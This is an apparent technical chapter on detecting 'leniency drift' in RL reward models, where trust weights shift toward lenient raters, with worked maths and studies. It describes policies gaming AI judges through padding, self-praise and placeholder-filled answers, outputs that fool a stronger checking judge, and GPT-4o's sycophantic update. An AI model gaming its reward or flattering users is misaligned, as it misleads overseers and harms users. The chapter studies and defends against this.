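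When a rater gives yes-or-no verdicts by approving everything above a pass mark on a recorded score, the developer can make it more lenient by lowering the mark. If only the verdicts exist, the developer can instead change a random share $f$ of the rejections into approvals. This also makes the rater less reliable, because it multiplies the difference between the true and false approval rates by $1-f$. If trust rises despite the lower reliability, that is strong evidence of a fault. If trust stays the same or falls, the result is inconclusive, because the loss of reliability may have hidden a reward for leniency.

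Scales with a maximum cause a similar problem, because a rater becomes less reliable when their raised scores are capped. Leaving the scores above the maximum avoids this, but the rule would never receive such scores in practice, and a neural network trust model may respond to them unpredictably. It is usually safer to subtract points from generous raters' scores and add points to strict raters' scores. The developer should also count how many scores reach either end of the scale.

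Adding a constant to all of a rater's scores doesn't test for leniency toward particular outputs. A rule might be unaffected by a constant two-point shift and still give more trust to a rater who is generous only to padded reports. The developer can test for this by adding points to those reports alone, but only after suspecting that padding matters. If the trust model also takes raters' written comments as input, changing the scores won't show whether praise in the comments affects trust.

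The recomputation also uses old outputs, so it leaves out the policy's response. In a live run, the policy would learn to produce outputs that the rater who had gained weight scores highly. Under the payoff rule, those higher scores would raise the rater's weight further, so the recomputed change may be only the first step of a larger one. A developer could include the response by training two copies of the agent from the same starting point, one with the shift and one without. This takes much more compute, and the two runs would also differ by chance, so each version would probably need several repetitions.

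## Trust that departs from accuracy on items of known quality

Gold items let a developer compare each rater's verdicts with the correct ones. To check for the second sign of leniency drift, the developer ranks the raters by trust weight and by the percentage of gold items they judge correctly, then compares the two rankings. If trust is based on reliability, the rankings should be roughly the same. A lenient rater who ranks much higher on trust than on accuracy has probably gained trust for some reason other than reliability.

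This treats accuracy on gold items as a measure of reliability, but accuracy also depends on which items are in the gold set. If a share $\pi$ of them are good, a rater with true approval rate $H$ and false approval rate $F$ is right about this share of the set:

$$\pi H+(1-\pi)(1-F)$$

For the three raters from the earlier examples, the order changes with the mix:

| Rater | Sensitivity | False approval rate | Correct when 90% are good | Correct when half are good |
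|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| B | 2 | 50% | 93% | 74% |
| C | 1 | 69% | 87% | 62% |

When 90% of the items are good, the test mostly measures willingness to approve good work. C therefore scores higher than A, and a rater who approved everything without reading it would score 90%, higher than both. When half the items are good, A scores highest and C lowest.

Gold sets made up mostly of good items are common, partly because standard advice produces them. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends gold tasks that are representative of the actual data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends that gold questions follow the same distribution as the other items, so that annotators behave the same way on both. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons for the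 imbalance: nobody knows the correct labels while collecting the items, rare failures are expensive to find, and discarding items from the common class wastes costly labels.

A fixed pass mark makes the problem worse. The project behind *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of labelled Arabic texts, discards all the labels of any annotator whose trust score falls below 70%. A developer might apply that cutoff to gold accuracy on a panel that included a strict counterpart of B, with the same sensitivity, who approves 50% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones. If half the gold items were good, both raters would score 74% and stay. If 90% were good, the strict rater would score 55% and lose all influence, while B, C and the rater who approves everything would pass.

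### High scores for undiscriminating raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives an example from SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5. For consistency, 89% of the summaries got a 5, so an annotator who always answered 5 would have an accuracy of 0.89. Mistral-v3 benefited from this skew because it also gave mostly fives. It scored 0.87 for consistency on the paper's measure of how well a model matches human annotators, compared with about 0.45 for the other models, but its correlation with the human scores on SummEval was only 0.12.

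Accuracy can be misleading when only 7.5% of items are bad, as with the code-feedback judges that Jain and colleagues studied. Approving every item would be right 92.5% of the time. A judge with the typical error rates is right about 91% of the time and the stricter Gemini 2.5 Pro about 82%, although the two are about equally sensitive.

Matching the overall approval rate is no safer, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label tweets. One, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of a 500-tweet sample as hate speech, exactly the correct share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, about 68 errors of each kind. With the same error rates, Zephyr would flag about 28% of a sample in which only 10% of the tweets were hateful.

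Zephyr was also clearly lenient on a related task, where it missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of inoffensive ones. A gold set for one kind of output is therefore weak evidence of a rater's leniency on another kind.

Collot and colleagues describe a case in which choosing the more accurate of two judges would have meant choosing the more lenient one. Their gold set had 1,000 items, of which 83 were policy violations. One judge missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable items, and the other missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge was more accurate, at 0.90 against 0.85, even though it missed nearly twice as many violations.

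### How an improving policy can start the drift

The same arithmetic affects trust weights learned from audits. Suppose each rater gives a yes-or-no verdict and loses weight by Ghasemi and Crowley's exponential update, with a loss of 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If a share $b$ of audited outputs are bad, a rater's expected loss per audit is

$$L=(1-b)(1-H)+bF$$

After $n$ audits, the typical ratio between the weights of two raters who started equal is

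$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=e^{\eta n(L_1-L_2)}$$

The more lenient rater 2 gains on rater 1 whenever it makes fewer errors in total, which happens when

$$b<\frac{H_2-H_1}{(H_2-H_1)+(F_2-F_1)}$$

Weight moves from A to B when fewer than about 28% of audited outputs are bad, and from A to C when fewer than about 15% are.

When 10% of items are bad, A's expected loss is 0.159 and B's is 0.070. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.5$, B outweighs A about 80 to 1 after 100 audits. The exact ratio varies with the random draw of audits, but if the two raters' errors are independent, A would be ahead in only about 2% of runs. A smaller learning rate only delays this result. At $\eta=0.1$, B needs 500 audits to reach the same lead.

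An agent can cross the threshold by getting better. If half of its outputs are bad at first, A outweighs B by about 170 to 1 after 100 audits. If the agent then improves until only 10% are bad, about 117 more audits cancel A's lead, and another 100 put B ahead by about 80 to 1. No rater has changed, and every audit was correct. Because the reward is the weighted average of the verdicts, a bad output now earns about 0.50 on average instead of 0.16. A good output earns 0.98 instead of 0.84, so the gap between them has shrunk by almost a third.

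This doesn't contradict Ghasemi and Crowley's guarantee, because their proof assumes that truthful raters have lower audit losses than biased ones. An audit sample of mostly good items can reverse that order.

The second sign would not reveal this drift if the gold set had the same mix of good and bad outputs as the audits. If all three raters start with equal weight and 10% of outputs are bad, 100 audits give B about 94% of the weight, C 5% and A 1%. Accuracy on a gold set that is 90% good also ranks them B, C, A. A gold set that is half good would reveal the drift because it ranks them A, B, C.

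### Whether the lenient rater deserves the weight

B judges more outputs correctly than A when 90% are good, and the formula for the training signal in the section on reliability and leniency also gives B a higher value at that mix, 1.86 to 1.63. If B's mistakes were random, it would be reasonable to give B somewhat more weight than A, but a lead of 80 to 1 would still be far too large. The weights that make the best use of both raters' verdicts were 1.88 for B and 1.67 for A, and they don't depend on the mix.

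The objection fails when B's mistakes are predictable, because the policy can then learn to produce the bad outputs that B approves. When B wrongly rejects a good output, the policy only loses some credit for work it should keep doing.

Suppose half of the bad outputs are padded and half contain factual errors, and B approves all the padded ones and none of the others. B's false approval rate is still 50% and its accuracy is still 93%. But with nearly all the weight on B, a padded output scores about 0.99, slightly more than a good one. The reward therefore doesn't discourage padding, and if padded outputs are easier to produce than good ones, the policy will probably pad more.

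Audits of live outputs would eventually reveal this drift, but a fixed gold set with no padded items would not. If A still approves only 16% of padded outputs and the rest of the policy's work is good, B makes more errors than A once padded outputs exceed about 14% of the total. If padded outputs reached half of the total, about 25 audits would erase B's lead, which would take roughly 250 training steps at a 10% audit rate. Trust would then move back to A, the policy would improve, and the drift could begin again.

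### Reporting the two error rates separately

A developer can avoid the dependence on the mix of good and bad items by reporting each rater's true and false approval rates separately. The first is computed only from good items and the second only from bad ones, so changing the ratio of good to bad items leaves both rates the same on average.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested this in a simulation comparing five ways to estimate the share of correct answers. That share was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in a separate labeled set. Only the estimate that used the judge's separate accuracy rates on correct and incorrect answers stayed unbiased throughout. The others either ignored the judge's errors or assumed that both sets had the same share of correct answers.

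The developer can then calculate each rater's sensitivity from the two rates, using the formula for $d'$, and compare trust with false approval rates among raters of similar sensitivity. A and B have the same sensitivity, so if B has much more trust than A, that suggests leniency drift. False approval rates alone are not enough, because a rater who rejects everything has a rate of zero. It also helps to calculate the false approval rate for each known type of fault, because B could approve every padded output and still average 50%.

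Collot and colleagues recommend a single number instead, balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on the two classes. Their argument starts from how a judge measures an improvement. If the share of good outputs rises by $\Delta x$, the share that the judge approves rises by

$$\Delta y=(H-F)\,\Delta x$$

A true improvement of ten points shows up as 6.8 points in A's ratings, 4.8 in B's and 2.4 in C's. The factor $H-F$ is Youden's index, and balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order. In the example with 83 violations, balanced accuracy is 0.81 for the judge that missed fewer of them and 0.75 for the other.

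They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the best judge was the one that most accurately ranked five models. Balanced accuracy picked that judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. When violations made up only 0.5% to 5% of the gold set, the loss from choosing by plain accuracy more than doubled. The simulated judges' error rates were random, from 0 to 1, so many judges did worse than guessing, and the exact percentages may not carry over to real panels.

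Balanced accuracy is a better basis for the second sign than percent correct, but it still mixes reliability with leniency. A and B are equally sensitive, yet A scores 84% and B 74%, because balanced accuracy falls as a rater's threshold moves away from the neutral point in either direction. B's strict counterpart would also score 74%. The developer needs both rates to tell a lenient rater from a strict one or from one who perceives quality poorly.

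### Finding enough bad items

A live sample from a good policy contains few bad outputs, so the developer has to add more. These could come from earlier versions of the policy or from other models. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions domain experts and programs that generate gold items automatically. A program could, for example, insert a known error into a correct piece of code.

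The developer should find bad items without using the verdicts of the raters under test, or correct for how those verdicts affected the selection. If all the bad items come from outputs that a strict rater rejected, that rater's measured false approval rate will be zero, because the sample excludes any bad items they approved.

Another option is to keep the live mix of items but give the rare class more weight in the calculation. Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of its class's share, so that every class counts equally. The annotator who always answers 5 would then have an accuracy of at most about 25%. But weighting cannot add information about bad items. A set of 90 good and 10 bad items has an effective size of only 36 after weighting, by the formula in the same paper.

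The number of bad items needed depends on how different the raters are. To compare false approval rates $F_1$ and $F_2$, with average $\bar F$, the usual formula for the number of bad items per rater is

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar F(1-\bar F)}+0.84\sqrt{F_1(1-F_1)+F_2(1-F_2)}\Big)^2}{(F_1-F_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Some results for the example raters:

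| Comparison | Known-bad items per rater | Gold items if one in ten is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (16% and 50%) | 29 | 290 |
| B and C (50% and 69%) | 102 | 1,020 |

A set in which half the items are good would need only 58 items for the first comparison. If the raters judge the same items and tend to make the same mistakes, a paired test may need fewer. Comparing many pairs requires more caution, because ten raters form 45 pairs and about two would appear different by chance at the 5% level.

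Common rules of thumb can leave a developer well short of these numbers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports one that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A rater with 10,000 labels would see 100 gold items, and only 10 would be bad if the gold items matched the live mix. If the rater approved five of those 10, their actual false approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Under this rule, a rater would see 29 bad items only after providing about 84,000 labels.

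Kotte suggests using 50 to 100 gold items, sampled by class. An even split gives 25 to 50 bad items, which is about enough to separate A from B but too few to separate B from C.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a more elaborate method, which starts with ten items of each class and then calculates how to divide the rest. For B at a 90% good mix, it would give roughly 50 bad items out of 200, compared with 20 in a live sample and 100 in an even split. The method is designed to estimate the policy's overall quality as precisely as possible, and most of the policy's output here is good, so it isn't the best guide for detecting lenient raters. Its formula also assumes that the judge is nearly perfect on both classes, which B is not.

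Over-sampling also helps with live audits if the trust update accounts for it. If the developer adds bad items until half of the audited items are bad, the exponential update again favours A, by about 170 to 1 after 100 audits. A is the right rater to favour, but that ratio exaggerates the difference between two equally sensitive raters. Calculating the weights from estimates of both rates avoids both problems.

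### Raters who change with the mix

Separate rates are independent of the mix only if raters behave the same way whatever mix they see. An AI rater's behavior may change with the mix if its prompt includes gold items as examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small Llama model four worked examples and asked it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They changed only the examples and compared the verdicts with human labels for 200 answers from each of two datasets.

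With three accepted examples and one rejected, the judge accepted 86% of the answers in the first dataset, while the humans accepted 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. With one accepted example and three rejected, it accepted 58% of the answers, wrongly accepting 33 and wrongly rejecting 30. The second dataset showed the same pattern.

In signal detection terms, the mostly accepted examples lowered the judge's threshold for approval but hardly changed its sensitivity. Its false approval rate was 76% with those examples and 38% with the mostly rejected ones, while $d'$ was about 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. Percent correct differed little, at 63.5% and 68.5%. On a gold set with 90% good items, the lenient version would look much better, with 87% correct against 72%.

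The evidence is limited because each skewed ratio was tested with only one set of examples, and the mostly accepted set also had a different mix of question types. Scores were also higher after an accepted example in a separate test that used single examples, which partly avoided that difference. A developer who fills a judge's prompt with examples from a mostly good policy may therefore make the judge more lenient. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging over several sets of them.

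Missing verdicts can also distort the rates. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, found that AI judges matched human labels with reasonably high consistency. Yet when given no examples, the judge Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every acceptable response it wrongly flagged. Its safety filter also refused to judge some responses, disproportionately the violations. If a developer leaves refusals out, the false approval rate covers only the bad items that the filter let through. Counting refusals separately for good and bad items shows how many verdicts are missing from each group.

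### When the gold labels are wrong

All of these methods assume that the gold labels are correct. Random errors in the labels mostly make the differences between raters look smaller. If 10% of the supposedly bad items are really good, the measured false approval rate is 10% for a perfect rater, 23% for A and 55% for B, so B still looks much more lenient than A.

Errors that the gold labels share with lenient raters are far more harmful. Suppose a gold set has 60 sound reports, 20 padded ones and 20 with factual errors, and the person who labelled it likes padding and marked the padded reports as good. A rater who judges every report correctly scores 80%, while one who errs only by approving padding scores 100%, with an apparent false approval rate of zero. If audits used the same labels and the same mix, 100 of them at $\eta=0.5$ would give the lenient rater about 22,000 times the weight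 of the accurate one. Reporting true and false approval rates separately doesn't help, because the padded reports are counted as good, and the accurate rater's lower true approval rate would look like severity.

Ghasemi and Crowley assume that noise in the audit signal averages out to zero. Even then, their theorem on raters who adapt guarantees a loss of influence only for those whose bias is more than twice the noise. If audits are typically wrong by one point, a rater who inflates scores by two points or less may keep their influence. The guarantee does not apply if the audit signal is consistently lenient.

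The way developers settle disagreements between labellers can introduce this kind of error. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, two people labelled each answer and disagreed on 30 of the 200 in one dataset and 28 in the other. Claude Opus 4.7 broke the ties and sided with the more lenient person. Ahmad and colleagues note that this makes their finding conservative, since a more generous standard makes the judge look less lenient. The same tie-breaking would hide some of the lenience from a developer trying to detect it. If all 30 disputed answers were wrong, the correct acceptance rate in the first dataset would be 41.5% instead of 56.5%.

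Majority voting among the labellers has a related weakness. Calderon and colleagues point out that with offensive language, the one annotator who objects may have noticed something the others missed. They suggest giving more weight to such items or to annotators who are more sensitive to offensive language. Either choice is a judgement about what counts as a bad output, so the developer should make it before seeing which raters benefit.

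One way to check the gold labels is to list the items on which otherwise reliable raters most often disagree with them. A second person can then relabel those items without seeing the raters' verdicts or the original labels. If the disagreements cluster around one feature, such as length, the gold labels may be wrong.

### When gold items are too easy

Developers could drop disputed items instead. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends gold questions whose answers are certain, because an item that splits opinion evenly cannot distinguish a thoughtful annotator from one who guesses. It also recommends that gold questions resemble the live ones. These requirements conflict when many live items are hard, because removing every doubtful item leaves a gold set that is easier than the live work.

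Easy items make lenient raters look stricter. Suppose the bad gold items are so obvious that A's and B's impressions of them are one standard deviation lower than their impressions of live bad outputs. B's false approval rate then falls from 50% on live outputs to 16% on gold items, and A's falls from 16% to 2%. The gap between them shrinks from 34 points to 14, and detecting it takes about 69 bad items instead of 29.

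Singer and colleagues found signs that item difficulty matters in practice. They compared CC-Rasch, their model that accounts for item difficulty, with methods that use gold labels to measure each rater. When the classes were balanced, a majority vote supported by gold labels found at least as much of the rare class as CC-Rasch. As the rare class became rarer, the gold-based methods fell further behind CC-Rasch. Singer and colleagues conclude that knowing the raters' abilities accurately is not always enough when the classes are very unbalanced.

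It is therefore better to keep some hard items whose answers are certain but take a lot of work to establish, such as code with a subtle error that a long test exposes. Reporting false approval rates separately for easy and hard items shows whether a rater's performance depends on obvious faults. Gold items should also include recent outputs, because training changes the kinds of mistakes a policy makes. Jain and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same for different models, and a policy late in training may differ from earlier versions of itself as much as two models differ from each other.

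Live approval rates offer a rough check on whether the gold rates still apply. If a rater approves a share $p$ of live outputs, the rater's two gold rates imply that the share of good outputs is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{p-F}{H-F}$$

When raters see comparable outputs, the formula should give about the same estimate of the share of good outputs for each rater. When 90% of outputs are good, A approves 77% and B approves 93%, and the formula converts both rates to 90%. If B's approval rate rose to 96% while A's stayed the same, the formula would estimate that 96% of outputs were good from B's approvals and 90% from A's. A lasting difference like this means that at least one rater treats live outputs differently from gold items. The formula can't show which one, so the developer would need to find the true quality of some new outputs that A and B judged differently.

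## Trust that rises while independent reviewers find the outputs worse

The third sign of leniency drift is that trust in some raters rises while independent reviewers find the policy's outputs getting worse. These reviewers score current outputs, whereas gold items can become outdated as the policy learns to make new kinds of mistakes. The reviewers' scores affect neither the reward nor the trust weights.

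To find out which raters are involved, a developer can compare each rater with the reviewers on the same outputs. At each checkpoint $t$ (a saved version of the policy), let $y_{m,i}$ be rater $m$'s score for output $i$ and $v_i$ the reviewers' score. The rater's gap is the average difference over the $N$ outputs that both scored:

$$g_{m,t}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_{m,i}-v_i)$$

A rater who scores every output two points higher than the independent reviewers do has a gap of two at every checkpoint. If the gap grows, and neither the rater nor the reviewers have changed, the policy must be producing more of what that rater overrates. Rising trust combined with falling review scores therefore indicates drift when the trust is moving toward raters whose gaps are growing.

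In this invented example, two raters score the same outputs on a ten-point scale:

| Checkpoint | Review score | D's score | D's gap | D's weight | E's score | E's gap | E's weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 7.45 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 7.50 |
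| 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 0.85 | 7.78 |

D is more lenient than E at first, but D's leniency is constant and does little harm. E starts out nearly accurate but overrates something the policy is learning to produce, such as padding. The reward rises at every checkpoint, although the outputs get worse after the second.

The raters' scores alone could not establish this. E's average rose by 2.5 points while D's fell by 0.5, which would also happen if the outputs had improved and D's scores had not reflected it. If the review score had risen from 5.0 to 7.5, E's gap would have stayed at 0.5 and D's would have fallen from 2 to −1, so moving trust toward E would have been correct.

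Small reviews can miss such changes. If the difference between a rater's score and the reviewers' score has a standard deviation of 2 points across outputs, reviewers need to score about 63 outputs per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point increase in the average gap. They need about 250 to detect a half-point increase. Reviewing answers to the same prompts each time may reduce these numbers.

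### When fixed leniency changes the gap

For raters who approve or reject, the gap can grow even if their leniency is fixed. Let $\pi$ be the share of good outputs, and suppose that the reviewers judge every output correctly. The gap between a rater's approval rate and the true share is then

$$g=F-\pi\,(1-H+F)$$

Rater B from the earlier examples approves 98% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones. If the share of good outputs falls from 60% to 40% for any reason, the gap between B's approval rate and that share grows from 19 to 29 percentage points, even though B judges as before.

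But B's approval rate also falls, from 79% to 69%. A rater with fixed error rates who approves good outputs more often than bad ones will always approve less as quality declines. Similarly, a rater who gives 8 to work worth 8 and 6 to work worth 3 still gives lower scores as the work gets worse, even though the gap between score and true worth grows from zero to three. Rising scores from a rater while the review score falls are therefore much stronger evidence of exploitation than a growing gap alone.

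### Experiments with a training judge and independent judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in language models trained to answer medical and science questions. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another model family, graded answers to a separate, fixed set of questions. Sonnet's grades had no effect on training. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, which is why developers often train with the cheaper judge.

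The researchers tracked four quantities:

- Sonnet's score, as the best available estimate of quality.
- The gap between the two judges' scores.
- The share of criteria that the training judge accepted and Sonnet rejected.
- The reward on the training questions, to check that training was still working.

In the medical run with the largest model, both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, Sonnet's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

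Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's curve by a constant, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. A fixed bias in yes-or-no verdicts does not produce a constant shift, as B's example shows, but the conclusion holds because fixed error rates would still move both curves in the same direction. Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, which is sensible because Sonnet may be severe. In Sunkavalli's audit, the same model scored Portuguese essays well below the human reference.

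Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not rule out a stronger judge whose errors change with the policy. Sonnet might, for example, have become unfairly harsh as the answers got longer. The outputs make this less likely. Late in training, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. The disagreements were also almost entirely in one direction. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge accepted and Sonnet rejected 41.5% of all criteria, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%.

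An average gap mixes long-standing errors with ones that the policy has just learned to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) isolated the new ones in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by looking only at criteria that the training judge had started to accept since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They measured the share of these new credits that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% for medicine and 19–28% for science.

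The difference between the two judges looked much smaller before training. Measured against the panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of criteria on the untrained model's medical answers, and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted 4.8%. A gold test at that stage would have shown which judge was more lenient but not how much the policy would exploit that leniency. The kinds of errors it exploited changed little during training. In the most common kind, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

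Nobody knows exactly what GPT-4o-mini overrates, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built known biases into the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They added 0.5 to an ordinary AI judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. The average gap between the biased and unbiased scores is therefore half the share of answers with that feature.

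The researchers tested each of the four biases on an instruction-following task and a medical one. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the format bias in the medical task, possibly because the policy rarely produced those features by chance. A flat gap can thus mean that the policy has not yet begun to exploit a rater's bias.

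On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased score as its reward, and 36.1 after training with that score plus a bonus for self-praise. The bonus was the intended difference between the two trained models, so it probably caused most of the 11-point gap between them. This comparison cannot reveal errors in the unbiased score, because both models were trained on it and any such errors cancel out of the gap.

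### A gap that stayed flat

Training against an AI judge doesn't always widen the gap. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding each answer with a judge's estimate of the probability that it was correct. They had calibrated the judge by adjusting its estimates so that about 80% of answers rated 0.8, for example, should be correct. They used the answer key to check the answers but not to train the model.

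The judge was slightly severe. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers for all 100 training steps, and the gap didn't grow. The model improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a separate test, about the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key and well above the 72.8% it reached with random rewards.

This result comes from a single run, by researchers testing their own company's judge. The run was also short. In Wang and colleagues' study, four of the six biases that the policy exploited took more than 100 steps to appear. Training steps aren't directly comparable across such different tasks, but a gap that stays flat for 100 steps is limited evidence that it would stay flat in a longer run.

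### What this implies for learned trust weights

These experiments show that a policy can widen a rater's gap while the policy's outputs get worse. Each experiment used a fixed training judge, so applying the results to learned trust weights is an inference. Whether trust then moves toward that rater depends on the update rule. A rule that uses ratings as the payoff would probably increase the rater's weight because the scores are rising. An audit-based rule would increase it only if the audits missed the exploited fault or covered too few bad outputs.

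No published experiment seems to have tracked trust weights, raters' gaps and independent review scores together. The closest is the study by Hosseini and colleagues, whose system learns how much to trust each expert while it trains a policy. In four simulated control tasks, where the true reward is known, the system learned good policies in cases where giving all experts equal weight failed. But the unreliable experts were noisy or hostile, and none was lenient toward a feature that the policy could learn to produce.

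*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, estimating how reliable each annotator is and giving more influence to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. Like the experts in Hosseini and colleagues' study, these annotators choose between two outputs, so they have no average score from which to calculate a gap. A developer could instead show the annotators pairs of early and late outputs. If an annotator increasingly prefers the late outputs while the reviewers prefer the early ones, the policy is probably exploiting that annotator.

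### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI shows what can happen when a deployed system gives more influence to lenient feedback. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

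The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy under control. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead with the ChatGPT update because of good results from A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the usual evaluations had raised no warning and that no test specifically measured excessive agreeableness.

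The case resembles leniency drift. Influence moved from a stricter signal toward users who tended to reward flattery, and the metrics looked good while people outside the reward loop had doubts. The A/B tests were a poor check because they measured the reactions of the same kind of people whose ratings had entered the reward.

OpenAI, however, describes adding a new signal, not a system that learned to trust one group of raters more than another. The testers gave general impressions instead of repeated scores, so there is no series of gaps to examine. OpenAI also changed several things at once, and The Decoder reports that the chatbot's memory feature made the effect stronger. The episode is good evidence that extra weight on lenient feedback can do harm, but not that learned trust weights will drift toward lenient raters.

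### Harder prompts

Review scores can fall because the policy is getting harder prompts. Some raters' gaps will then grow too, as B's did when the share of good outputs fell. Agnihotri and Kapoor observed such a change when they trained a separate copy of their model only on problems that it usually got wrong. The judge's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, so its gap was +0.11, compared with about −0.05 on the full set of problems.

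The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout that run, so the policy wasn't exploiting it. But a developer who gradually moved from ordinary problems to hard ones could see the gap grow and accuracy fall, which looks very much like exploitation.

The remedy is to review answers to the same prompts at every checkpoint, as Yang and colleagues did. Some prompts should come from the training set and some should be new, because a policy can learn a rater's mistakes about individual questions without applying them elsewhere. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found this in language models trained to answer factual questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, so a review of new prompts alone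 would have missed most of the effect.

### Reviewers who change

The review score will also fall if the reviewers become stricter, which can make a stable policy appear to be getting worse. Human reviewers may come to expect more as they see better work, and the company behind an AI reviewer may change the model version. If all raters score the same outputs, stricter reviewing increases every rater's gap by the same amount, so it cannot explain why E's gap grows and D's does not.

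Rescoring old outputs, which can show whether a rater has changed, works for reviewers too. At later checkpoints, raters and reviewers both score a frozen set of early outputs, undated and mixed with new ones. For each rater, the developer then compares two gaps measured at the same time:

$$e_{m,t}=g_{m,t}^{\text{new}}-g_{m,t}^{\text{frozen}}$$

A constant change in the strictness of the rater or the reviewers affects both gaps equally, so it cancels out and leaves the change due to the outputs.

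In the invented example, suppose that at checkpoint 4 the reviewers rescore the frozen outputs from checkpoint 1 and give them 4.5 instead of 5.0, while D and E score them as before. The new outputs also get 4.5, so they are no worse than the frozen ones. But E's gap is now 1.0 on the frozen outputs and 3.5 on the new ones. E's overrating has grown by 2.5 points even after the correction, so the policy is still exploiting E.

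The frozen set should include outputs from several stages of training. Reviewers may learn to notice padding only after seeing a lot of it. They would then give padded outputs lower scores but score the unpadded early ones the same as before. If the set includes older padded outputs, a drop in their scores would show this change. The reviewers may have improved, in which case the earlier review scores were too high.

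### Other raters who get worse

Trust can also move toward E because D has become less reliable. A tired rater who starts scoring at random may keep the same average, so the gap won't show the problem. The developer should also calculate how closely each rater's scores follow the reviewers' from one output to the next.

If D's correlation with the review has fallen sharply, reducing D's weight is reasonable. E's growing gap is still a problem because the weights must sum to one, so E gains the weight D loses whether or not E's ratings justify it. The developer needs better raters here, since any division of weight between these two would reward poor work.

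### Reviewers with the same blind spots

When reviewers overrate the same features as the raters, exploitation is harder to detect. If E gives padded outputs three extra points and the reviewers give them two, the policy's move toward padding widens E's gap by only a third of the true amount. If the reviewers also give them three, the gap stays flat and the review score may rise. A flat gap is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the reviewers don't share the raters' biases.

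*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges used in training, describes a policy trained with a judge that reasons before it scores. The policy's outputs fooled both that judge and the stronger judge that was supposed to measure their true quality. They won 89.6% of comparisons in a creative writing test.

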